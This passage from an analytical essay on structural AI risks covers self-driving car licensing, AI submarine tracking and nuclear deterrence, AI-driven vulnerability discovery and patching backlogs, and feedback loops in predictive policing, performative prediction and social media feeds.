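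Licensing requires a check before a system can cause harm. When Uber was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, the state of Arizona held companies that kept an operator in the car only to the rules for ordinary traffic. The state's oversight committee for self-driving cars met only twice. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, one member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation" without improving safety much.

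Pennsylvania took a stricter approach after the crash. From July 2018 it invited companies to apply for a permit, and applicants had to describe how they trained operators and kept them attentive. To test at more than 25 mph, a company needed either a second operator in the front seat or enhanced training for a single one. The state required more information from all six applicants before approving them, and all six were using two operators by the time of the NTSB's report. Applying was voluntary, but every company testing in the state applied because a permit served as a stamp of approval.

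This evidence is encouraging, but it is only about procedures, and the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether state rules make testing safer. Some rules may even backfire. California requires companies to report each year how often their driving systems hand control back to a human. Critics point out that a company can improve its figures by letting the system keep driving in situations where a more cautious design would hand over control.

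State licensing also leaves companies free to test where the rules are weakest. San Francisco regulators quickly stopped Uber's tests there after its cars ran red lights, as Morris notes, while Arizona let the company continue. The federal government asked developers only for voluntary safety reports, and by late 2019 it had received 16, while California alone had issued 62 testing permits. The NTSB recommended that the federal regulator require the reports and evaluate them.

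The NTSB investigates incidents without assigning blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide what went wrong. Uber gave investigators detailed data from its self-driving car after the crash. During the investigation, it went back to two operators per car, installed cameras that immediately warn an inattentive driver, stopped suppressing emergency braking and set up an independent safety department. In Uber's simulation, the software it was using by September 2018 would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

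It is hard to say how much of this the investigation achieved, because Uber had also commissioned an outside review and Arizona's governor had suspended the company's tests. Pennsylvania officials said the crash had significantly influenced their guidance, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death. No official could stop the use of a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers, so a licensing scheme for such models would have to apply before release.

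## How working AI systems change deterrence and cyber defence

Pressures inside Uber made an AI system less safe. A working AI system can also affect the people around it, and Kilian's second category, the antecedent AI system cause, covers such effects. Some of Kilian's examples end in misuse, such as when people repurposed drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons. It is easier to see what the category adds when the AI does a legitimate job well, as in the two cases below, where AI finds an enemy's missiles and finds software flaws so that people can fix them.

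### Why states hide their missiles

A state has a second-strike capability if it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. In a 2026 interview for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, the security analyst Nikita Lalwani called this capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence and said that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides have it.

States protect their missiles by putting them in hardened structures such as bunkers or by concealing them. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers depend on concealment. A bunker may survive an attack even if the enemy knows where it is, but a submarine is highly vulnerable once found.

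AI is well suited to tracking a rival's missiles, because sensors produce far more sonar recordings and satellite images than human analysts can go through. If state A trains a model that can pick out the few that matter, its rival, B, has reason to worry about losing its missiles before it can use them. In a crisis, B's government might send its launchers out of their bases, put its forces on higher alert, or prepare to fire as soon as its radar picks up an attack. A's government can't be sure that these preparations are defensive, much as Berlin couldn't be sure about Russia's precautions in July 1914. If a war follows, the two sides may fight it without using AI.

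Zwetsloot and Dafoe expected such fears to put pressure even on defensively minded states to escalate first. The strength of that pressure depends on what striking first would achieve. Say that B's leaders rate their loss at 100 if A attacks first, and at 90 if they attack first and A retaliates. If they think A will attack with probability *p*, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*. Attacking is the lesser evil only if

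100*p* > 90, or *p* > 0.9

While A's submarines remain hidden, B gains little by striking first, so B's leaders would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming. But if B can track A's missiles too, striking first might cut B's loss to 40, and a 40% chance of attack would be enough to justify it. A's leaders can make the same calculation about B, so the more one side fears an attack, the more reason the other has to fear one.

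Better tracking is therefore most likely to provoke a first strike when both sides have it. If only A has it, B is more likely to disperse its launchers or keep its forces ready to fire at short notice. These steps are much less drastic than an attack, but they make a false alarm more dangerous.

### Finding every submarine

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists what an attacker would have to do at once to disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker would have to stop the rival from launching on warning, which means firing back when sensors detect an attack, before a warhead lands. It would have to track every missile submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes. Against Russia or China, it would also have to find mobile launchers on land, which those countries can disperse when tension rises. The Foundation for American Innovation, which published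 the same article, calls a truly successful strike nearly impossible because attackers don't know where all the targets are and their missiles are not fast and precise enough.

AI can remove only some of these obstacles. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. A model may be able to pick out a faint signal from background noise, but only if a sensor was close enough to record it. Detections also go out of date. Six hours after being detected, a submarine moving at five knots could be 30 nautical miles away, so the area to search would have grown to about 2,800 square nautical miles. Launchers on land are easier to find, since radar satellites work at night and through cloud. But crews can hide them in tunnels or among decoys, or drive them away while the attacker's missiles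 are in flight.

The attacker also needs to find nearly everything, because according to AI Frontiers one submarine can launch hundreds of warheads. If B has ten submarines at sea and A has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others, A's chance of sinking all ten is only 35%:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A would need a 99.9% chance of sinking each submarine to have a 99% chance of sinking them all. Smaller nuclear powers are more exposed. Britain relies on submarines and keeps at least one on patrol at all times. If only one is at sea, a 90% chance of sinking it is a 90% chance of destroying the whole force on patrol.

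*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but success would be too uncertain to justify the risk. The attacker could target the rival's command system instead of its missiles, but that attack would also have to succeed completely.

### When suspicion is enough

B may be afraid long before A's tracking system is good enough to use in an attack. With the ten submarines above, there is a 65% chance that at least one survives to retaliate, which ought to deter almost any government from attacking. But that leaves a 35% chance that B loses every submarine it has at sea, and few governments would be comfortable with that risk. B's leaders might still stay calm if they trusted A's leaders not to gamble, but such trust is often scarce in a crisis.

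In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US general John Shanahan warns that AI systems able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it can retaliate. Kilian argues that even a "suspected ability" to destroy an arsenal could upset deterrence. Kilian also cites Russia's so-called leak about Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea drone that could carry a thermonuclear warhead, as an example of how news of a weapon can damage trust.

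Suspicion of this kind is hard to dispel. A navy that can track its rival's submarines has good reason to hide this, because the rival would change its patrols if it knew. There is also no good way for a navy to prove that it can't track them. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't confirm that a government has no software for analysing sonar recordings. B might therefore go on fearing tracking even if A gave it up. This is why the risk can be structural even when only two states are involved and one of them built the system. The case for calling it structural would be much weaker if B could verify that A had given up tracking.

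It is also uncertain how much of the fear AI would cause. According to Kilian, concern about remote sensing has been growing for over a decade, and better sensors might have worried B just as much without AI. B could also respond by building quieter submarines and more decoys, in which case better tracking would start a balancing loop and the main result might be higher spending. The structural account predicts that governments that feel exposed will keep more weapons on alert or leave themselves less time to decide whether to fire. If they learned of better tracking and did neither, that would be evidence against the account.

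The argument shows that an AI system could help to cause a war in which it plays no part, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible the scenario was. No nuclear crisis has yet tested the prediction.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Computer security offers much more evidence, because people publish the flaws they find. The important factor is the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Van Evera's argument that railways favoured the defender was about the same balance on land. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that many people worry AI will strengthen cyber attack more than cyber defence. This could worsen the cybersecurity dilemma, in which states feel pressure to break into one another's networks before a conflict starts.

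AI models have become good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit. This ought to help defenders, but someone still has to confirm that each flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and every user has to install it. An attacker needs only one valuable system that is still unpatched.

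A software patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maintainers changed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers have found hackers getting better at using AI to make this comparison.

A simple calculation shows how fast repairs have to be. Say that attackers have a 2% chance each month of discovering a certain flaw for themselves, and that defenders need three months to find, patch and close it everywhere. The chance that attackers get there first is about 6%:

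1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06

If AI raises attackers' monthly chance of finding a flaw to 10%, their chance of finding it before it is repaired is 27%. Cutting the repair time to one month lowers that chance to 10%, and getting back to 6% would take repairs in about 17 days. When attackers find flaws five times as fast, defenders have to fix them about five times as fast to be as safe as before.

The danger from a long list of unrepaired flaws therefore depends on whether attackers can find the same flaws, since these were in the software before anyone listed them. The AI company Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search other people's software for flaws, reports in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that different searchers are increasingly finding the same ones. This is some evidence that attackers can now find them more easily too.

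Anthropic will therefore give maintainers less time to fix a flaw before publishing it. For reports sent from January 2027, the deadline will drop from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, though Anthropic will agree to other timelines for flaws that can't be fixed so quickly. Publishing a flaw warns users and pushes maintainers to act, but if no patch is ready, it also shows attackers where to look. Anthropic accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will include a patch or workaround with its reports where it can.

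### Twice as many vulnerabilities

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck says that researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

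Some of the increase has other causes. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions cleared backlogs, more security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the growth of software. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, adds that more organisations can now issue the official identifiers. To avoid unreliable reports, the research group Epoch AI looked only at flaws reported by 21 notable organisations. It considers it almost certain that part of the increase comes from flaws becoming easier to find.

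Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck finds that this share has stayed stable. If it stays stable, twice as many recorded vulnerabilities would mean twice as many exploited ones. But we can't safely infer such a doubling. If wider access to identifiers has added minor flaws to the total, the share depends partly on how people record vulnerabilities. Zero Day Clock declines to calculate the share, largely for this reason.

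The number of exploited flaws is a better guide, but the available counts differ. Google's researchers found 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for the year would be about 210. The Next Web's count of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication has changed much less, from 196 in 2024 to 194 in 2025 and roughly 200 in its latest figures. Discovery has clearly sped up, but how much exploitation has sped up is much less clear.

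Flaws that AI helped to find don't seem unusually useful to attackers. In its report on the first half of the year, VulnCheck (2026) attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was, for now, helping vulnerability research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

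### Who does the repairs

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, part of an effort called Project Glasswing, shows where repairs get stuck. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a dashboard:

| Stage (2 November 2026) | Number |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
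| Findings that maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings for which maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The stages do not form a simple sequence, because 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers and may include false alarms. Anthropic says human review limits the pace.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck calculated a lower fix rate from Anthropic's ledger, a public register of 7,349 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he excluded duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of the remaining findings, 217 were marked "fixed", and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. That puts the fixed share at about 4%, compared with 12% from the dashboard's figures. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the dashboard includes every finding for which maintainers have released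 a patch, even if the ledger doesn't yet mark it as fixed. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its critique with an advertisement for its own products.

Both percentages may make the maintainers look slower than they are. Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between early September and early November, so many of the reports were probably recent. Even so, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 more fixes in those two months, while the number of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000.

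Some reports don't need a repair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports. According to Poireault, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Checking false reports leaves maintainers less time to fix real flaws, so a large number of reports can slow repairs.

Repair seems to go better when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the software. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Olivier (2026) notes in *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier* that Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in July 2026, against 309 a year earlier. The Next Web reports that Oracle has also moved from quarterly to monthly patches. The whole explanation may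 be that large companies have more staff than most open-source projects, but their incentives also differ. A company suffers the consequences if it ignores flaws in its own product, but it can take credit for finding flaws in volunteers' code and leave them to do the repairs.

This explanation is partly structural, but how one finder behaves can still matter. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks each finding and supplies evidence before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of those flaws now have fixes. If large searches could do as well just by reporting more carefully, the problem would be due less to structure than to how a few companies run their programmes.

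### Attacks on unpatched software

Attackers can begin exploiting new software flaws within a day. In seven countries, VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, a free medical-records system that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five new OpenEMR vulnerabilities within 24 hours of the flaws receiving official identifiers. VulnCheck had itself published many of the new flaws. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses.

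The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

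If AI reduces the time and money an attack takes, more organisations will need to be careful. A small clinic that was once not worth attacking may become a target. If it installs its patches promptly, the attacker can try another clinic. An organisation's own conduct may therefore explain why it was harmed when others were not, but the number of organisations harmed depends partly on how easy attacks are.

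The attacks are still misuse, since somebody intends each of them. The structural claim is that AI has changed the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, so the same amount of ill will does more damage. This is easier to test than the claim about submarines. The cause would look much less structural if a handful of groups were behind most of the attacks, as the 12 addresses might suggest, and arresting them brought the number of attacks back down permanently. The claim would also be weaker if exploitation grew no faster where AI had made attacks easier than where it had not.

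Defenders may also catch up. Attackers would then exploit fewer flaws even as AI models found more, so AI's ability to find flaws would reduce the risk. Some defenders already repair flaws at the necessary scale. APNIC gives the example of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which used AI-assisted search to find and fix hundreds of flaws in a single release cycle.

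## How feedback loops amplify harm

The contest between attackers and defenders in computer security contains a balancing loop. More attacks give companies a reason to install patches faster, which leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit. The contest may also contain reinforcing loops, for example if money from successful attacks pays for more attacks. Whether the harm grows or fades depends on how strong and how fast each loop is.

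### Reading a loop diagram

A causal loop diagram shows quantities joined by arrows from cause to effect. A plus sign on an arrow means that a rise in the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise have been, and a fall makes it lower. A minus sign means that the effect moves in the opposite direction from the cause, not that the effect is bad.

The maize hoarding from the earlier example makes a loop with three arrows:

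price → (+) hoarding → (−) maize on sale → (−) price

Each minus sign reverses the direction of the change, so two of them cancel out and the loop is reinforcing. The loop can also push the price down. If the price starts to fall, growers sell their stocks and it falls further.

The extra planting by farmers elsewhere makes another loop:

price → (+) planting → (+) harvest → (−) price

This loop has only one minus sign, so a rise in price leads to pressure for the price to fall, which makes the loop balancing. Any loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and all others are reinforcing.

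The signs don't show timing. Growers can start hoarding the same day, but new maize takes months to grow, so people may go hungry before the balancing loop has any effect. A delay can also make a balancing loop overshoot. If farmers everywhere plant extra maize after a year of high prices, the resulting glut may push the price so low that they plant too little the following year.

Reinforcing loops eventually reach a limit. Growers run out of maize to hoard, or buyers run out of money, but people may starve long before either happens.

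### How much of a change comes back

The strength of a loop is its gain, the fraction of a change that returns after one trip round. Suppose the forecast raises the price of maize by 10 cents a kilo, and growers then hoard enough to raise it by another 5 cents. That rise leads to another of 2.5 cents, and so on. The gain is 0.5, and the rises add up to 20 cents, twice the original one. For any gain *g* between 0 and 1, the total effect of a change of 1 is

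1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

| Gain | Total effect | Trips before 90% of the total has arrived |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 44 |

Small differences in gain matter most when the gain is close to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total effect from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total from 5 to 10. A strong loop can therefore be made much less dangerous without being broken, since lowering its gain from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total effect.

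If the gain is 1 or more, each return is at least as large as the one before, and the total grows until something limits it. The loop may then continue without its original cause. If the forecasters withdrew their forecast, the price would come back down at a gain of 0.9, but at a gain of 1 or more, hoarding alone would keep it high. These cases are hard to tell apart early on. After three trips, a loop with a gain of 0.95 has multiplied the original change by 3.7, and one with a gain of 1.05 has multiplied it by 4.3. The first will level off at 20 times the original change, while the second will keep growing until something outside the loop limits it.

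The formula also works for mild balancing loops, which have a negative gain. With a gain of −0.5, the total change is 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the original.

### Kilian's two loops

Kilian uses a causal loop diagram to present two reinforcing loops, one in the information supply and one in the balance of power. Put into words, the information loop runs roughly as follows:

manipulative content → (−) public trust → (−) government counter-campaigns → (+) manipulative content

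Disinformation lowers people's trust in what they read. A government facing a distrustful public may use AI to spread its own narratives, which add to the targeted messaging that made people suspicious. Kilian also expects distrust to encourage more people to spread disinformation, a shorter loop that would have the same result.

The power loop concerns states that doubt one another's restraint:

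trust between states → (−) untested AI in defence systems → (+) fear of a rival's advantage → (−) trust between states

A government that distrusts its rival puts AI into its defence systems before testing it properly. The rival then fears falling behind, and trust declines further. Competition between states and between AI companies can speed this up. Kilian describes the integration of AI into networks as a virtuous circle in the best of times that can turn vicious in a crisis. This fits a reinforcing loop, which amplifies improvements as well as setbacks.

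Kilian's diagram gives the direction of each effect but no measured strengths. The same arrows could describe a loop with a gain of 0.1, which adds 11% to the original change, or one with a gain above 1. A diagram may also leave out loops that work the other way. People who trust nothing they read may be harder to deceive. If so, propaganda would be less effective, and its makers might produce less of it. That loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing, but we can't tell from the signs alone whether it is stronger than the loop Kilian draws.

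In democracies, regulators, legislatures and journalists can push back against a dangerous trend, but even a strong response could come too late. Kilian points out that regulators and legislatures often lack technical skills and respond slowly compared with the pace of AI development.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing creates a feedback loop simple enough to analyse exactly. Police departments use software to forecast where crime will happen, and send officers there. The officers record the crimes they find, and those records go into the next forecast, so more patrols in an area lead to more recorded crime there, which leads to more patrols.

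Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model a feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in one area and a black ball for each in the other. Every day, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

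Even when crime is equally common in both areas, the patrols settle at a split that depends on the starting records and on luck. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely in the long run, including one that sends nearly all the patrols to one area. The department never learns that the areas have equal crime, because it gathers little evidence from the one it rarely visits.

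Unequal crime rates make the outcome more extreme. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to one area and an 11% chance in the other. If patrols were proportional to crime, about 52% would go to the second area, but in the urn model all of them eventually do. The number of new records from an area depends on both its crime rate and how often officers visit, so the second area's share of new records is, on average, slightly larger than its share of existing ones.

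"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. If both areas start with the same number of records, the ratio between them grows, on average, only as the eleventh root of the growth in the busier area's records. That area would need about 30 billion times its original number of records to receive 90% of the patrols:

9¹¹ ≈ 31 billion

In practice, luck in the early records would matter much more than a difference this small. A department that discards old records can reach an extreme much sooner, because each new record then makes up a larger share of those it keeps. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, giving each record a 1% chance of being discarded each day. Patrols assigned in proportion to crime would have spent 56.7% of their time in the area with more drug use, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending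 them there all the time.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because people can call the police from an area that no officer has visited. If reports and discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of the patrols in the long run. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, it gives the area with more crime 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. This is a large improvement, but only if residents report crime at its true rate, however many police are around. Ensign and colleagues doubt that they do, and found that the commercial program PredPol seemed to remain vulnerable to the loop in simulation even with many reports.

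"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" also proposes a remedy that does not change the forecasting software. If the police spend 90% of their time in one of two areas, the department should discard 90% of the records of crimes they discover there and 10% of those from the other area. This cancels the effect of spending more time in one area. In 300 simulated years of PredPol forecasts, the forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct rates when the records were unfiltered, but fluctuated around those rates when the records were filtered.

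This is strong evidence that honest record-keeping and working software can produce a harmful loop. The crimes in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show how often real departments fall into one. Kilian may be right that all structural risks involve feedback loops, but a harmful loop is not necessarily a structural risk in the sense that Shah and colleagues use. This loop would not be one if a single department or software company could correct it by filtering the records, because changing one actor would then be enough.

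### When retraining settles down

A feedback loop can arise wherever people act on a model's predictions and then use the results to train the next model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). Their example is a bank that charges a loan applicant more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default. The extra interest then makes default more likely.

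Some numbers, adapted from a coin-tossing example in their paper, show what happens when the bank retrains its model. Suppose the average default rate is 50%, but 60% of a certain group would default on ordinary terms. Suppose also that each percentage point of extra risk the model predicts leads to higher interest, which adds 0.3 points to the actual rate. The first model predicts that the group's rate is 10 points above average. Once the bank uses this model, the difference becomes 13 points. A model trained on the new data predicts 13 points, which leads to 13.9, and the figure settles at

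10 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14.3

This is the gain formula with a gain of 0.3. Perdomo and colleagues call the result performatively stable, meaning that if the bank uses the model and then retrains it on the resulting data, it gets the same model back.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining always settles:

ε < γ / β

Here ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model, meaning the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ (gamma) and β (beta) describe the loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions that training is meant to reduce. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large γ means that the penalty rises steeply on either side of the best model. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data changes.

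The condition is equivalent to εβ/γ < 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so the loop gain can't exceed this number. If it is below 1, retraining leads every starting model to the same stable point. If the condition fails, retraining can keep changing the model forever. In an extreme example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. The model's prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 with each retraining. Something similar could happen if an app warned drivers about traffic on one road, they all moved to another, and they all moved back after seeing the next day's forecast.

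A stable model can still do harm. In the loan example, the model eventually predicts the group's default rate correctly, at 64.3%, but its own predictions cause 4.3 percentage points of that rate. An auditor who compared the predictions with the outcomes would find no error.

The model with the smallest average error would be even worse for the borrowers. By Perdomo and colleagues' formula, it would predict a default rate of 75% and produce an actual rate of 67.5%. Its average error is smallest despite this overestimate because the higher interest pushes more of the group into default, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't arrive at this model because it treats the latest data as given, but a system that minimised its errors while accounting for its own influence could.

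Later work has made the theory more realistic. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) allows people's response to a model to depend on their current situation, so that some groups can adapt faster than others. The original theorem left out these delays. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the requirement about the curvature of the loss, which neural networks often fail to meet, but makes a stronger assumption about sensitivity.

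Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove the limit on sensitivity by choosing at random among the models that a learning algorithm has produced over time, instead of looking for one stable model. If the algorithm has "no regret", meaning that in the long run its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, this mixture is stable however strongly people respond. The result holds even when responses jump suddenly, as when schools give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Once εβ/γ exceeds 1, a single stable model may not exist, and finding one can be computationally intractable.

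*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) explains why loops may settle even when a model strongly influences what it predicts. For example, a platform might predict how long people will watch each video and display those with the highest predictions most prominently. Watch time then depends partly on a video's quality, which the model can't change, and partly on the prediction. Hardt calls the strength of the first influence α and that of the second β, so β here is the loop gain and is unrelated to the β in the earlier theorem. If β is between 0 and 1, repeated retraining brings the prediction to a stable point at α/(1 − β) times the quality, but there is no stable point at β = 1.

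A platform can control a stronger loop by penalising large predictions, a common technique called regularisation. A penalty of size δ (delta) divides the gain by 1 + δ. If the gain β is 1.5, retraining without a penalty makes the predictions grow without limit, but a penalty of 1 lowers the gain to 0.75. The predictions then settle in proportion to quality, so the best videos still come first. Quality supplies information from outside the loop, as residents' reports do in the policing model.

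That reassuring result assumes that promotion affects every video equally. Hardt also works out the case where it doesn't. Suppose α is 1 and two videos are equally good, but the gain is 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second, perhaps because people can't resist clicking on the second once they see it. Without a penalty, the stable predictions are 2 and 10 times their quality. The platform would promote the second far more, and its own data would seem to justify this.

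Hardt also shows how to measure the gain, the kind of number that Kilian's diagram lacks. In the simplest version of the model, without a penalty, the gain is the ratio of one change in the predictions to the change before it. If one retraining moves a prediction by 10 minutes and the next moves it by 9, the gain is 0.9. Researchers can calculate this before the loop settles. The method fails if people's tastes change for other reasons between rounds, because the ratio then mixes the two effects.

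### Do content feeds drive people apart?

Social media platforms use algorithms to choose the posts in each user's feed, and many people blame these algorithms for political polarisation. Kilian treats the algorithms as a prime example of AI changing society, and describes a belief that they gradually make people's preferences more predictable, usually by making them more extreme. The loan example shows that a system could reduce its errors this way, but it doesn't show that real feeds do so.

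*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual explanation of polarization as a loop in which people engage with posts that match their politics, the algorithm treats this as interest and shows them more such posts, and their views harden. Each step increases the next, so the loop is reinforcing if every step is real.

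Kilian adds that social media is widely believed to have contributed to the Brexit referendum result and the outcome of the 2016 US election, through microtargeting by firms such as Cambridge Analytica and through Russian interference, with algorithms amplifying both. A widespread belief is weak evidence, and Kilian doesn't estimate how many votes changed. The claim also combines two mechanisms, targeted advertising and algorithmic amplification. A campaign can pay to show tailored advertisements to selected voters without any feedback loop, and if it sets out to deceive them, this is ordinary misuse. Proof that such advertising worked would therefore not show that feeds polarise people by themselves.

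Experiments offer better evidence about feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these people used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Piccardi and colleagues note that a related experiment on exposure to sources from people's own political side also found no effect on polarisation.

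Gauthier and colleagues tested whether an algorithm's effects might persist after it is switched off. In the summer of 2023, they ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both switching it on and switching it off.

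Switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes, but switching it on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

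The reason seems to be that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who had switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. Users still follow those accounts after turning the algorithm off, so the accounts' posts appear in their chronological feeds too. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

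This is good evidence for part of a loop in which the feed affects whom people follow, and whom they follow affects the feed. It also weakens the case that the Meta results prove algorithms harmless. But it doesn't support the claim about polarisation, because neither switch affected people's party loyalty or their hostility towards the other party. The algorithm moved opinion in one direction, mainly among Republicans and independents, instead of driving the two sides apart. Gauthier and colleagues also caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the study could not measure, and that the effects may be specific to X in 2023.

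Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on hostility when they changed the feed more selectively. In the summer of 2024, they gave X users a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved such posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. The 1,256 people who completed the study rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds had not changed, those who saw fewer of these posts were 2.1 points warmer, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder.

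These effects are small, but Piccardi and colleagues compare them to about three years of change in the United States as a whole. They came from a single week, though the surveys don't show how long they lasted. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys within the feed but not in the one taken after the experiment.

The loop also requires the platform's algorithm to respond by showing more hostile posts, and the evidence for that step is weaker. People engaged more with political posts than with other posts, which could lead an algorithm to promote politics in general. But hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate ones, and seeing more or fewer of them did not significantly change how often people liked or shared posts. If hostility brings no extra engagement, maximising engagement would not by itself lead an algorithm to favour hostile posts over other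 political content.

All these experiments compare individual users on the same platform, so they could miss a larger feedback loop. Politicians and news outlets may write angrier posts because they expect an algorithm to show those posts to more people, and users with a chronological feed would see them too. If so, changing one person's feed would have little effect even if the algorithm had made politics more hostile for everyone. To detect this, researchers would have to change the algorithm for a whole region or country and compare it with similar places.

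The gain of the loop within a single user's feed would be easier to measure. Researchers could add 100 hostile posts to people's feeds over a week, then stop and count how many more such posts the platform's algorithm showed them than it showed a control group. Ten extra posts would suggest a mild nuisance, while ninety would suggest a serious problem.

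## Race dynamics between companies and between states

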